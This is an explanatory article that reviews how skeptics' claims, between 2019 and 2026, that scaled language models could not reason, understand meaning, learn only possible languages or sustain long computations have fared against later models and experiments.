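# Skeptics' predictions that scaled language models could not reason, plan or understand

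## The claims and how to score them

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write. Between 2019 and 2024, as companies built ever larger models, some researchers and critics said that these systems would never acquire physical common sense, arithmetic, mathematical reasoning, planning, abstraction or understanding, or at least not through size alone. Some of these statements described existing models, while others were forecasts that could turn out to be wrong. People on both sides of the argument have tended to confuse the two, so a fair score has to start with what each critic said and which models they meant.

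### Next-word prediction and what came after it

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the model receives a stretch of real text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that really came next. This lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that piece. After "the capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" a high p and "cheese" a very low one. To produce text, a program picks one of the likelier pieces, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Nothing in this procedure deals specifically with sums, objects or plans. A model picks up any ability to handle them because that ability helps it predict text. A model that has had only this training is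 called a base model.

Scaling means making a model larger and training it on more data with more computation, without changing the method.

A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. It helps because the earlier steps become part of the text the model reads as it continues. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook since updated, describes two ways to get a chain of thought. One is to show the model a few problems with worked solutions, and the other is to add "Let's think step by step" to the question. A reasoning model is a language model with additional training to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training is mostly reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to a rewarded answer, on problems that a computer can check. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described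 the first well-known reasoning model as a specialised extension of the step-by-step trick. That description is fair but limited, since the new training changes the model's parameters, which the trick does not.

Five dates are enough to place most of the claims:

- February 2019, GPT-2. OpenAI, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), presented it as a direct scale-up of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters (1.5 billion) and more than ten times the data. OpenAI listed some of its failures too, including stories in which fires burn under water.
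- May 2020, GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept nearly the same method and went to 175 billion parameters. They also trained seven smaller versions, and on most tasks scores rose fairly smoothly with size.
- March 2023, GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained it to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of answers steer the training. OpenAI gave neither its size nor the computation it took.
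- September 2024, o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced this reasoning model, whose scores rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem.
- November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI released the former on 17 November, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Its predecessor, by the account in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, came out of work on next-word training, reinforcement learning and alignment together. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company describes a model that works on ill-defined problems for days and directs hundreds of subordinate agents.

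Most of the evidence in the dispute comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less informative over time. One reason is that models may reach the top of the scale. According to OpenAI, by September 2024 the best models did so well on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH that the scores no longer distinguished between them. Another reason is contamination, which occurs when the test problems, perhaps with their answers, turn up in a model's training data. This happens easily because developers train on text from the web, where people post test questions. Brown and colleagues searched for such overlap, found that it made little difference on most of their tests, and marked with an asterisk or withheld the results where it might have.

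### Who said it could not work

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, has been the most persistent critic. In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) called for a hybrid system with built-in explicit knowledge and reasoning, instead of ever more data and computation. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist who studies commonsense reasoning, often writes with Marcus. In a December 2023 comment on *On being wrong about AI*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Davis called his own record at predictions of every kind "dismal". Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and for years Facebook's chief AI scientist, thinks that text is too limited a source and that machines must learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that a system with access only to the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Noam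 Chomsky, also a linguist, holds that children are born with the principles of grammar, and thinks we can learn little about language from a machine that lacks them. Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning, says that language models can suggest plans but that something else must check those plans. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designed a set of abstraction puzzles, equates intelligence with how efficiently a system learns new skills, and gives little credit for skills a model absorbed from its training data.

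The skeptics disagree about what language models lack. According to Marcus, when he published GPT-2's counting mistakes in October 2019, LeCun attributed them to a quirk of numbers and a lack of training on them. In his essay *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (2020), Marcus rejected as absurd the idea that text alone is too little, and pointed to a six-word story about unworn baby shoes that any reader understands without a picture. A system that learned everyday physics from text would therefore count against LeCun's view more than Marcus's. Marcus also named a result that would count against his own side. He wrote that if a system with no built-in grammar could really converse and reason, that would be a powerful indictment of linguistics.

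Some of the most pessimistic forecasts came from people who were not critics of the field. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, put models below 10% on competition mathematics even after specialised training, citing Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks's group had built the benchmark used to measure progress, and judged from the early scores that scaling alone would be an impractical way to master it. In *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023), researchers trying to improve GPT-2's arithmetic taught it to add and subtract by splitting numbers into their digits, and concluded that multiplication demands "a higher level of reasoning".

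### Four kinds of claim

A failure report is a statement that a particular existing model gets something wrong. Marcus gave GPT-2 a sentence about two trophies on a table and one more, and it continued with a total of five. Later models can't make that report false, but a better experiment on the same model can undermine it. The blogger Scott Alexander ran such an experiment in his 2022 post *My Bet*, where he gave Marcus's old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which looks like ignorance of New Jersey. But when Alexander asked what the first language of someone from Trenton most likely is, it answered "English".

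A critic who makes a scaling claim predicts that larger models of the same kind will still get the answer wrong. The cognitive scientist Steven Pinker was asked, in effect, whether each new GPT would avoid the previous one's blunders, and said that perhaps it would, but he doubted it. Marcus's version is harder to test. In a reply that Alexander quotes in *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*, Marcus granted that the chance of a right answer on any given example had gone up, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Testing that claim requires different questions that probe the underlying problem, since the original examples no longer will.

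An in-principle claim is the stronger claim that no system trained or built in this way can ever have the ability in question. Aaronson reported in 2023 that many of his academic colleagues expected language models to stall soon because they would run out of fresh internet text, which is a scaling claim. He reported that they also expected the models never to reach the heights of human creativity, which is an in-principle claim.

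An understanding claim concerns what happens inside the model, whatever its answers are. Marcus wrote that GPT-2 understood human relationships no better than ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked almost entirely by matching keywords. Alexander disagrees with Marcus about scaling but accepts that better answers do not settle this kind of claim. He observes that somebody could have patched any single silly habit of ELIZA's, and a critic could still have said that the patched program had nothing like human intelligence. Pinker makes the same reservation about his own forecast, saying that even if the blunders vanished, that would not show that human language works the way GPT does. Measurements of a model's internal workings can bear on such a claim in a way that a test score alone cannot.

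A later system can therefore refute only scaling claims and in-principle claims. Both have the form "every system in class C fails at task T", so a single success by a member of C refutes them. A scaling claim covers larger models of the same kind, while an in-principle claim covers those models and others. A success from scaling alone therefore refutes both claims, but a success that needed a new kind of training may refute the in-principle claim without refuting the scaling claim.

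### What a score needs

Scoring a prediction starts with its original wording, because paraphrase makes a claim stronger. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a well-known AI sceptic. He found that a hostile list on Reddit had counted Zitron as wrong for predicting that OpenAI would collapse within two years. Zitron had written that it would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu left that prediction out of the score because it was close to a tautology. Similarly, Marcus wrote in his GPT-2 essay that the experiment in learning from raw data had failed "so far", which is a much weaker claim than that it would never succeed.

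The date matters because it determines which systems count as later ones. A claim that models will "never" do something can be refuted at any time but never confirmed, so its best possible score is "not refuted yet", which counts for more after ten years than after one.

Scoring also depends on which systems a prediction covers. A narrow reading of a prediction about language models covers only larger base models, while a wide reading also includes the reasoning models built on them. OpenAI gives the narrow reading some support in its description of o1, where it says that the limits on scaling the new training differ substantially from those on scaling next-word training. Which reading is fair is disputed. GPT-4 is hard to classify because it is a scaled model with further training, and its size has not been published.

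A test must fit the claim and avoid contamination. Alexander ran a near-copy of each of Marcus's prompts alongside the original, in case OpenAI had fixed the model's answers to the famous ones. A test also needs a pass mark, preferably set beforehand. Alexander scored the newer model between five and seven out of nine on prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the grading was.

Finally, whoever scores the claims has to decide whether one success is enough. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. It scored 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 answers. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points with the 50 submissions per problem that the rules allowed, which put it around the middle of the human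 field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the gold-medal line. Whether a prediction of "no gold medal" was correct therefore depends on how many submissions the model is allowed.

Selection can bias even a careful score. The sceptical claims that people still quote are disproportionately the ones that aged badly. Luu tried to guard against this kind of bias by collecting predictions without regard to how they had turned out. Aaronson admits to the opposite bias. He had put the burden of proof only on people who expected dramatic change, even though predicting little change is also a forecast.

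### An invented example: "language models will never multiply"

Suppose that somebody wrote this sentence in January 2020 and left it at that. The verdict depends on how one fills in the rest.

| What the sentence might mean | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models get products wrong | Tests on models of January 2020 | A failure report; later models are irrelevant |
| No base model will ever get a random two-digit product right | GPT-3: 19.8% right with no examples shown | Refuted in May 2020 |
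| No base model will get 90% of them right | GPT-3's best: 29.2%, with examples shown | Survives GPT-3 |
| No language model, reasoning models included, will multiply well enough for an examination without calculators | o1: 11.1 of 15 AIME problems on average | Refuted in September 2024 |
| No language model will get 99% of ten-digit products right without a calculator | None of the results above | Needs its own test |
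| Models may give right products but do not grasp multiplication | No test score | An understanding claim |

The GPT-3 figures come from Brown and colleagues, who gave the model 2,000 random problems and accepted only exact answers, so even the lowest score means about 400 correct products. A defender of the sentence could reply that the model may have memorised many of the answers, since there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Brown and colleagues checked for memorisation in three-digit addition and subtraction. They found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions in the training data, and the wrong answers often came from a forgotten carry, as they would if the model were calculating. This is decent evidence against memorisation, but they searched for only two ways of writing each problem and did not check products. Longer numbers are a better test, because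 there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them.

The level of reliability required affects the verdict just as much, because a model may be able to multiply and still be too unreliable to trust with multiplication. A model that gets 20% of randomly chosen multiplication problems right will get at least one of ten right about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but all ten right only about once in ten million tries. A model that is right 99% of the time will get a hundred problems in a row right only about 37% of the time.

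The AIME row holds only on the wide reading, because o1 is not a base model. If a model passes the numbers to a calculator program and copies out the answer, most people would say the calculator did the multiplying. The claim would then be wrong about AI products but still untested for language models.

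## The argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that language models cannot learn what words mean because they are trained only on text, and text alone cannot show anyone their meaning. They based this argument on what goes into the training, not on mistakes the models made. Three years later, Chomsky and two co-authors made a similarly sweeping claim in a newspaper, with examples that anyone could check.

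### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller use "form" to mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to convey or bring about, such as getting somebody to open the window. Intents concern things outside language, which can be as abstract as a bank account or an imaginary world. Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between form and intent, written as a set M of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use e to convey. Understanding e means recovering i from it, and listeners have to infer much of i themselves. For example, someone who hears that a photographer "asked me to do a Napoleon" has to work out that this refers to a hand tucked inside a coat.

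In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and type messages to each other over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. But one day A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks about B's experiences with it. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it copies what B used to write after similar-looking messages, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this, but only because A reads a meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus's response would reveal that it was not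 B.

In their second case, somebody trains a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never shows it what any program does when it runs. A tester then asks the model for a program's output. Here "meaning" has an exact definition, the function from a program's inputs to its outputs. Bender and Koller agree that the test is absurdly unfair, but they say this is their point, because the unfairness comes from what is missing in the training data.

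The argument has six steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain expressions and nothing else.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover that relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.
5. People keep forming new intents about new situations, and nobody can keep replying sensibly to those without knowing the relation.
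6. So a sufficiently sensitive test will expose any language model.

### What would count against it

Someone who stops at step 4 is making a claim about understanding that is close to a definition. If meaning includes a link to the world, and the model never had one, then the model does not understand, and no behaviour could show otherwise. Steps 5 and 6 add a claim about behaviour, that a system trained on text must in principle fail at some point.

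Bender and Koller seem to have emphasized different parts of the argument. In his essay *To Dissect an Octopus*, the language-processing researcher Julian Michael collected the arguments from the conference where they presented the paper. Koller told people there that unrestricted conversation would eventually expose the octopus. Bender wrote that the story was meant to show what is missing from a model's input, and that whether the octopus could fool A was not really the point.

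Bender and Koller move from one reading to the other in a passage on translation. They observe that some systems had learned to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. They say that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but then suggest that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. A defender of the argument could say the same about any task, and someone who always does so is no longer predicting anything about behaviour.

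Even the behavioural half is hard to refute, because it is only a claim that the model will fail some unspecified test. A model could pass a thousand tests and the claim could still be true. As Michael says, the claim is weak, which is partly why neither side could persuade the other with evidence.

### The bear and the sums

Bender and Koller did run two small trials, though, and one led to a definite prediction. In December 2019 they gave GPT-2 the bear emergency as the opening of a story, in which a survivalist is about to tell a man called Robinson what to do with his sticks. They printed the first five continuations without selecting. In one, the survivalist tells Robinson to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and in another he tells him to strap the sticks to his chest and run away. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". Four continuations gave seven,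 six, ten and five, and the fifth contained no number. They concluded that the sum was beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM".

That last remark is a claim about what language models can do in principle on a specific task, and it turned out to be wrong almost immediately. GPT-3, a pure language model by the paper's own definition, came out before the July conference. According to Michael, the blogger Gwern Branwen ran the paper's prompts through GPT-3 and found that it got the arithmetic right. The prediction was wrong even on the narrow reading, since the only important change was scale.

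The bear result is less clear. Branwen got reasonable-sounding advice from GPT-3, but only by working on the prompt, and Michael points out that GPT-3 had almost certainly been trained on official advice about handling wildlife. It may have recalled that advice rather than worked out how to make a weapon from the materials at hand. Michael also criticizes the GPT-2 trial, because GPT-2 was trained to continue web text plausibly, and a plausible story can contain terrible advice. A bad answer may therefore show only that nobody had asked the model for a good one. Today's chatbots have been further trained to answer users' questions, and they handle both prompts without special prompting. They have probably also been trained on text about the octopus, so a fair version of the catapult test would need a device that nobody has written about.

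### Does text really leave the world out?

Most of the replies dispute step 3. It proved hardest to defend in the Java case, because the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are lines specifying the value a function must return for a given input. To predict how such a line ends, a model has to work out what the function does. Bender and Koller heard this objection before they published and granted that a learner might pick up the meaning of Java that way, but replied that its builders would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret tests. Michael answers that tests are easy to recognise from their syntax. His argument seems stronger, because text about programs does contain evidence of what the programs do.

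Michael changes the octopus story to address ordinary language. In this version, the octopus has worked out from the messages where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to washed out, without knowing what any of the words refer to. When it comes ashore, A shows it a few examples of light, dark, warm and so on. It can then pick out lavender, though nobody on land has explained that word to it. Michael argues that it learned the word partly underwater and partly on the beach. Bender said at the conference that a "toe hold" in the world, combined with the structure in text, could in principle get a learner a long way. If so, the dispute is about how much contact with the world a learner needs.

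Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, dispute step 1 instead. They hold that a word's meaning lies mostly in its conceptual role, or how the concept connects with other concepts. People understand "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" although there is nothing to point at. A postage stamp made of glass, or one that existed only online, would still be a stamp because of its connection with payment, letters and delivery. A model can learn connections like these from text. Bender and Koller had called text a projection of people's intents and thought it hopeless to reconstruct the intents from it. Piantadosi and Hill use the same image to argue the opposite, citing work in mathematics which shows that one can sometimes recover the shape of a many-dimensional system from a record of a single dimension. That work shows only that a projection can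 be enough, and it would take experiments, including measurements inside the models, to find out whether text is enough. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) raises the philosophical objection that even theories which explain meaning by inference need some contact with the world, for example to tie the word "cat" to the sight of one.

Others have tried to settle step 3 with proofs. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked what a learner could get from assertions, which are passages that give indirect clues to what expressions mean, much as unit tests do. The learner had to build representations that match whenever the meanings match. The paper showed that this can be uncomputable, so no program could do it in every case. As *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*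 (2026) explains, the problem arises in languages where the meaning of an expression depends on context, and the proof requires exact success. A learner that was nearly always right would still count as a failure, so the theorem is of little help in predicting how well a real model will do.

A year later, *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022) gave a result in the other direction. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The proof assumes that sensible writers seldom state what they have already implied. Someone who has written that all the dogs barked is unlikely to add that some dogs barked, so the probabilities of text contain information about which sentences entail which. But the model in the proof knows those probabilities perfectly, and entailment is a relation between sentences rather than the link to the world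 that Bender and Koller wanted.

The 2026 paper is limited to what a speaker means on a given occasion, and it allows for approximate answers. It concludes that text without the surrounding situation leaves out something a listener needs. This supports Bender and Koller on how people understand each other face to face. But the same should hold for a person who reads a transcript of the conversation, and nobody takes that as proof that the reader doesn't know English.

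Another reply is that words must refer to things, but speakers don't each need personal contact with those things. Most people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Peano, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. According to the 2026 survey *Agentic Large Language Models*, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that models trained on the community's text may inherit reference in much the same way. If they are right, the octopus's word "coconut" refers to coconuts. The octopus still couldn't pick one out on a beach, so the reply answers the definitional part of the argument but not its prediction of failure. *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports that in 2022 about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

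### Parrots, pictures and feedback

In 2021 Bender and her co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots". By Piantadosi and Hill's summary, the charge is that the models predict sequences of words without access to the intentions behind their training text and without intentions of their own. This is a claim about understanding, so no exam result refutes it. Piantadosi and Hill address that claim directly, replying that a language model, unlike a parrot, has rich internal states that cause what it writes and carry some meaning.

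People often apply the phrase, and the octopus, to systems that the 2020 argument does not cover. Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings of text. They said that a system might well learn some meaning if its training included photographs, signs of whether communication had succeeded, or even reading tests with marked answers. GPT-3 fits their definition, but GPT-4 does not, because its training included human feedback and it accepts images as well as text. Reasoning models don't fit it either, because programs they write during training are usually checked by running them, which provides the evidence missing from the Java example. Bender and Koller limited their claim in advance, which few critics did, so the success of today's chatbots cannot refute it on that narrow reading.

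Bender has not softened her position since. In a February 2026 lecture quoted by Voices of VR, she said that neuroscientists use and debate the metaphor that the brain is a computer, but that "the computer is a brain" is public relations by technologists.

### Chomsky's apple and stubborn John

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a *New York Times* essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) went further than Bender and Koller by making in-principle claims about named products. They claimed that programs like ChatGPT have "ineradicable defects" and that the programs' predictions will always be "superficial and dubious".

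Their first example is an apple. "The apple falls" is a description, and "the apple will fall if I open my hand" is a prediction. An explanation also covers what would have happened otherwise, in this case that the apple would not have fallen without gravity. In their view, machine learning only describes and predicts, and never posits a cause.

Their second example is the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to", which means that there is no point in talking to John. They thought a program might well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people. "John ate" means that John ate something, so by analogy "too stubborn to talk to" would mean too stubborn to talk to somebody.

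They do not say that they put either example to ChatGPT. The one conversation they print is about the ethics of making Mars habitable. ChatGPT declines to take a side, which they attribute partly to restrictions imposed by its programmers. Current chatbots interpret the sentence about John correctly and can explain its grammar. They also produce the counterfactual about the apple on request. Neither success is strong evidence, because the essay printed both answers and they were probably in the training data of any later model. New sentences make a better test. In "Ana is too honest to lie", the possible liar is Ana, but in "Ana is too honest to lie to", it is someone else. The apple example is a weak test even when reworded, because physics textbooks explain falling apples so often that the explanation is easy to reproduce. If the objection is that the model writes the explanation without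 really positing a cause, then it is another claim about whether models understand.

### Impossible languages

Researchers have tested only the third of the essay's examples. Chomsky and his co-authors say that an inborn universal grammar limits which languages humans can learn, while programs like ChatGPT learn humanly possible and impossible languages "with equal facility".

The standard example of an impossible rule is one that counts words. English turns "The dog will bark" into a question by moving the third word to the front. But in "The dog in the corner will bark" the word that moves is the sixth. The rule depends on the word's place in the structure of the sentence. Linguists know of many such rules in human languages, but of none that can only be stated by counting.

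Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, built a set of impossible languages by altering English text. In some they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or by a fixed rule. In others they reversed all or part of it. In the subtlest group they replaced the ending of each present-tense verb with a marker later in the sentence. For example, "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", with the marker S four words after the verb. For each language they trained small GPT-2 models from scratch, five times with different random starting points, and compared their perplexity with that of models trained on ordinary or nearly ordinary English. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p that training reduces. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely next pieces of text.

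The models always learned the English-like versions most easily. Random shuffling was by far the hardest to learn, while reversal was close to English and the counting languages were closer still. A finer test measured only how well each model predicted the marker. The models learned to predict it four words late, but less well than when it came straight after the verb. Kallini and colleagues concluded that the claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages equally easily was wrong, at least for GPT-2 and altered English.

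*Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) restates Chomsky's position and objects that randomly shuffled words have no structure and so are not a language. Hunter (2024) raises a different objection in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*. The experiment compares a marker four words away from the verb with one right next to it, so the easier language may be easier only because the distance is shorter. A counting rule should instead be compared with a structural rule that also works at a distance, such as one that puts the marker after the verb's whole object.

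The result then failed to carry over to other languages. In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) trained GPT-2 on nine languages and six altered versions of each. The real language was easier for the model in 28 of the 54 comparisons, and about 27 would be expected by chance. The training details differed from Kallini's, which may explain some of the disagreement. The measure also gave inconsistent results for fully reversed text. Reversed English was slightly easier than English in Ziv's tests, but in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which used a single training run for each language, the model's final error on reversed text was more than twice its error on natural text.

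All of this concerns a model from 2019, but the essay was about ChatGPT. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with larger models from the Llama and Qwen families. The table gives the extra perplexity on each impossible language relative to its English-like control, with model sizes in parameters.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (about 0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen 2.5 (14 billion) |
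|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle by a fixed rule | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| Marker four words late | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

The gap shrinks with model size for every language that has a rule to learn, and it almost disappears for the counting language. Only the random shuffle gets relatively harder, as one would expect if it contains nothing to learn. The two Qwen columns are the fairest comparison, because the model families differ in more than size. Still, the Llama and Qwen models had already been trained on trillions of words or word pieces of ordinary text before Jia and colleagues trained them further on the altered English, so, unlike a child learning a first language, they were adapting one they had already learned.

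Adult humans can also learn impossible languages. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) points out that in a 2003 experiment by Mariacristina Musso and colleagues, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as accurately and as fast as the real language. Linguists on Chomsky's side stress that a language area of the brain responded differently to the impossible rules. The decisive experiment would be to raise children on an impossible language, but that would be deeply unethical, as *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) says. So the evidence about humans comes from existing languages and short laboratory studies.

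This claim also differs from most sceptical predictions because it is about models succeeding where people cannot. On the evidence so far, "equal facility" was too strong a description of GPT-2 on some altered languages, but it becomes more accurate as models grow. That gives linguists who want to use the models as stand-ins for children reason to worry, but it is no reason to expect a model to misread an English sentence.

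## Arguments from how the models compute, and the case of arithmetic

A language model writes its answer one piece at a time and does about the same amount of computation for each piece. Some critics argued from those two facts alone that a language model could never reason reliably, regardless of its size or training data. Arithmetic became a standard test of this claim because anyone can make up a new problem and check the answer.

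### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun made one such argument on a March 2023 slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and repeated it in an interview the following year (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). An autoregressive large language model (LLM) uses its own earlier output as input when it generates each new word. He argued that each new word has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable answers. If this chance, e, is the same for every word and independent of what came before, an answer of n words is still reasonable with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

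| Error rate per step, e | Chance that 1,000 steps are all right | Steps at which the chance falls to one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1 in 23,000 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 37% | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 90% | about 6,900 |

The last column comes from solving (1 − e)ⁿ = ½ for n. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) drew a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a short test, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. The formula allows e to fall, so even on LeCun's assumptions it sets no fixed limit on task length.

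The assumptions are also doubtful. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". The formula also requires that the model never corrects a mistake and that any wrong step ruins the answer. This is true of unchecked long division, but most writing can survive a badly chosen adjective, and a model can recover from a wrong step in its chain of thought.

Accuracy need not fall to zero on long tasks if a model can correct its mistakes. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proved a version of the result in which a model that has gone wrong recovers at each step with probability at most c. If e is the chance of an error at each step and sₙ is the chance of being right after n steps, then sₙ ≤ (1 − e − c)sₙ₋₁ + c. As n grows, this bound levels off at c/(c + e), which is 90% when e = 0.01 and c = 0.09. Dziri and colleagues expected c to be tiny because they took it to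 be the chance of reaching the right value by luck after starting from a wrong one. That is reasonable for a model that never checks its work, but not for one that does.

Reasoning models are hard to reconcile with the simple formula, because OpenAI found that o1 gave better answers when it thought for longer. Under the formula, if the error rate e were 0.001 per word, a chain of thought of 10,000 words would contain no errors about once in 22,000 attempts, so longer thinking should make answers worse.

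Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions directly. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't have to plan or recall facts, so any failure was a failure to carry out instructions. Qwen3-32B, the best of the small and medium-sized models in this trial, nearly always got the first step right, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without a chain of thought.

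Earlier errors made later ones more likely, which is worse than LeCun's assumption that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of wrong ones, and the models made more new errors as that share rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters still had this weakness, but the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed equally accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be partly because the set-up removes a reasoning model's old thinking between turns, since ordinary models also did better when the researchers removed their history.

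Sinha and colleagues also measured how long a list of words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, handled 2,176. By LeCun's formula, that implies an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per addition, although a model may add the numbers in any order, so this is not strictly a chain of 2,176 dependent steps. LeCun's argument therefore holds up much better on the narrow reading, which covers only models that answer without a chain of thought, than on the wide one.

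### A million steps, and a working day

A much weaker model can complete a far longer task if something catches its mistakes. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this on the Tower of Hanoi with gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 per move, a model working alone would finish the puzzle less than once in 10⁴⁵⁵ attempts.

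Meyerson and colleagues asked for only one move per call, supplying the general strategy, the current position and the previous move each time. A program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, and kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to the same answer, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ). For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong answer about once in a billion times, which gives roughly a 99.9% chance of getting all the moves right. The actual run had no errors, though one step needed 18 rounds of voting.

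Sinha and colleagues had found that voting barely helped on their adding task, but they voted only on the final output, after errors had accumulated. The Hanoi run succeeded because it voted at every step. This refutes the idea that a long computation must fail if its steps are unreliable. The run is weaker evidence about the language model itself, because people supplied the strategy, and an ordinary program passed the position from one step to the next and counted the votes.

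LeCun's account still fits a single uninterrupted run well. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for the same puzzle, with shuffled disk labels so that they could not recall a known solution. Their accuracy fell as the problems got longer, along the curve expected from small random errors adding up. The paper uses this result to argue against a different sceptical claim, that the models' reasoning itself collapses on longer problems.

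Ordinary work gives more chances to notice a mistake and fix it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times human experts on software tasks and then estimates how long a task an AI agent can finish. An agent here is a model that can run programs and act on the results. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the agent should complete half the time. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. The formula (1 − e)ⁿ does not account for adapting to mistakes.

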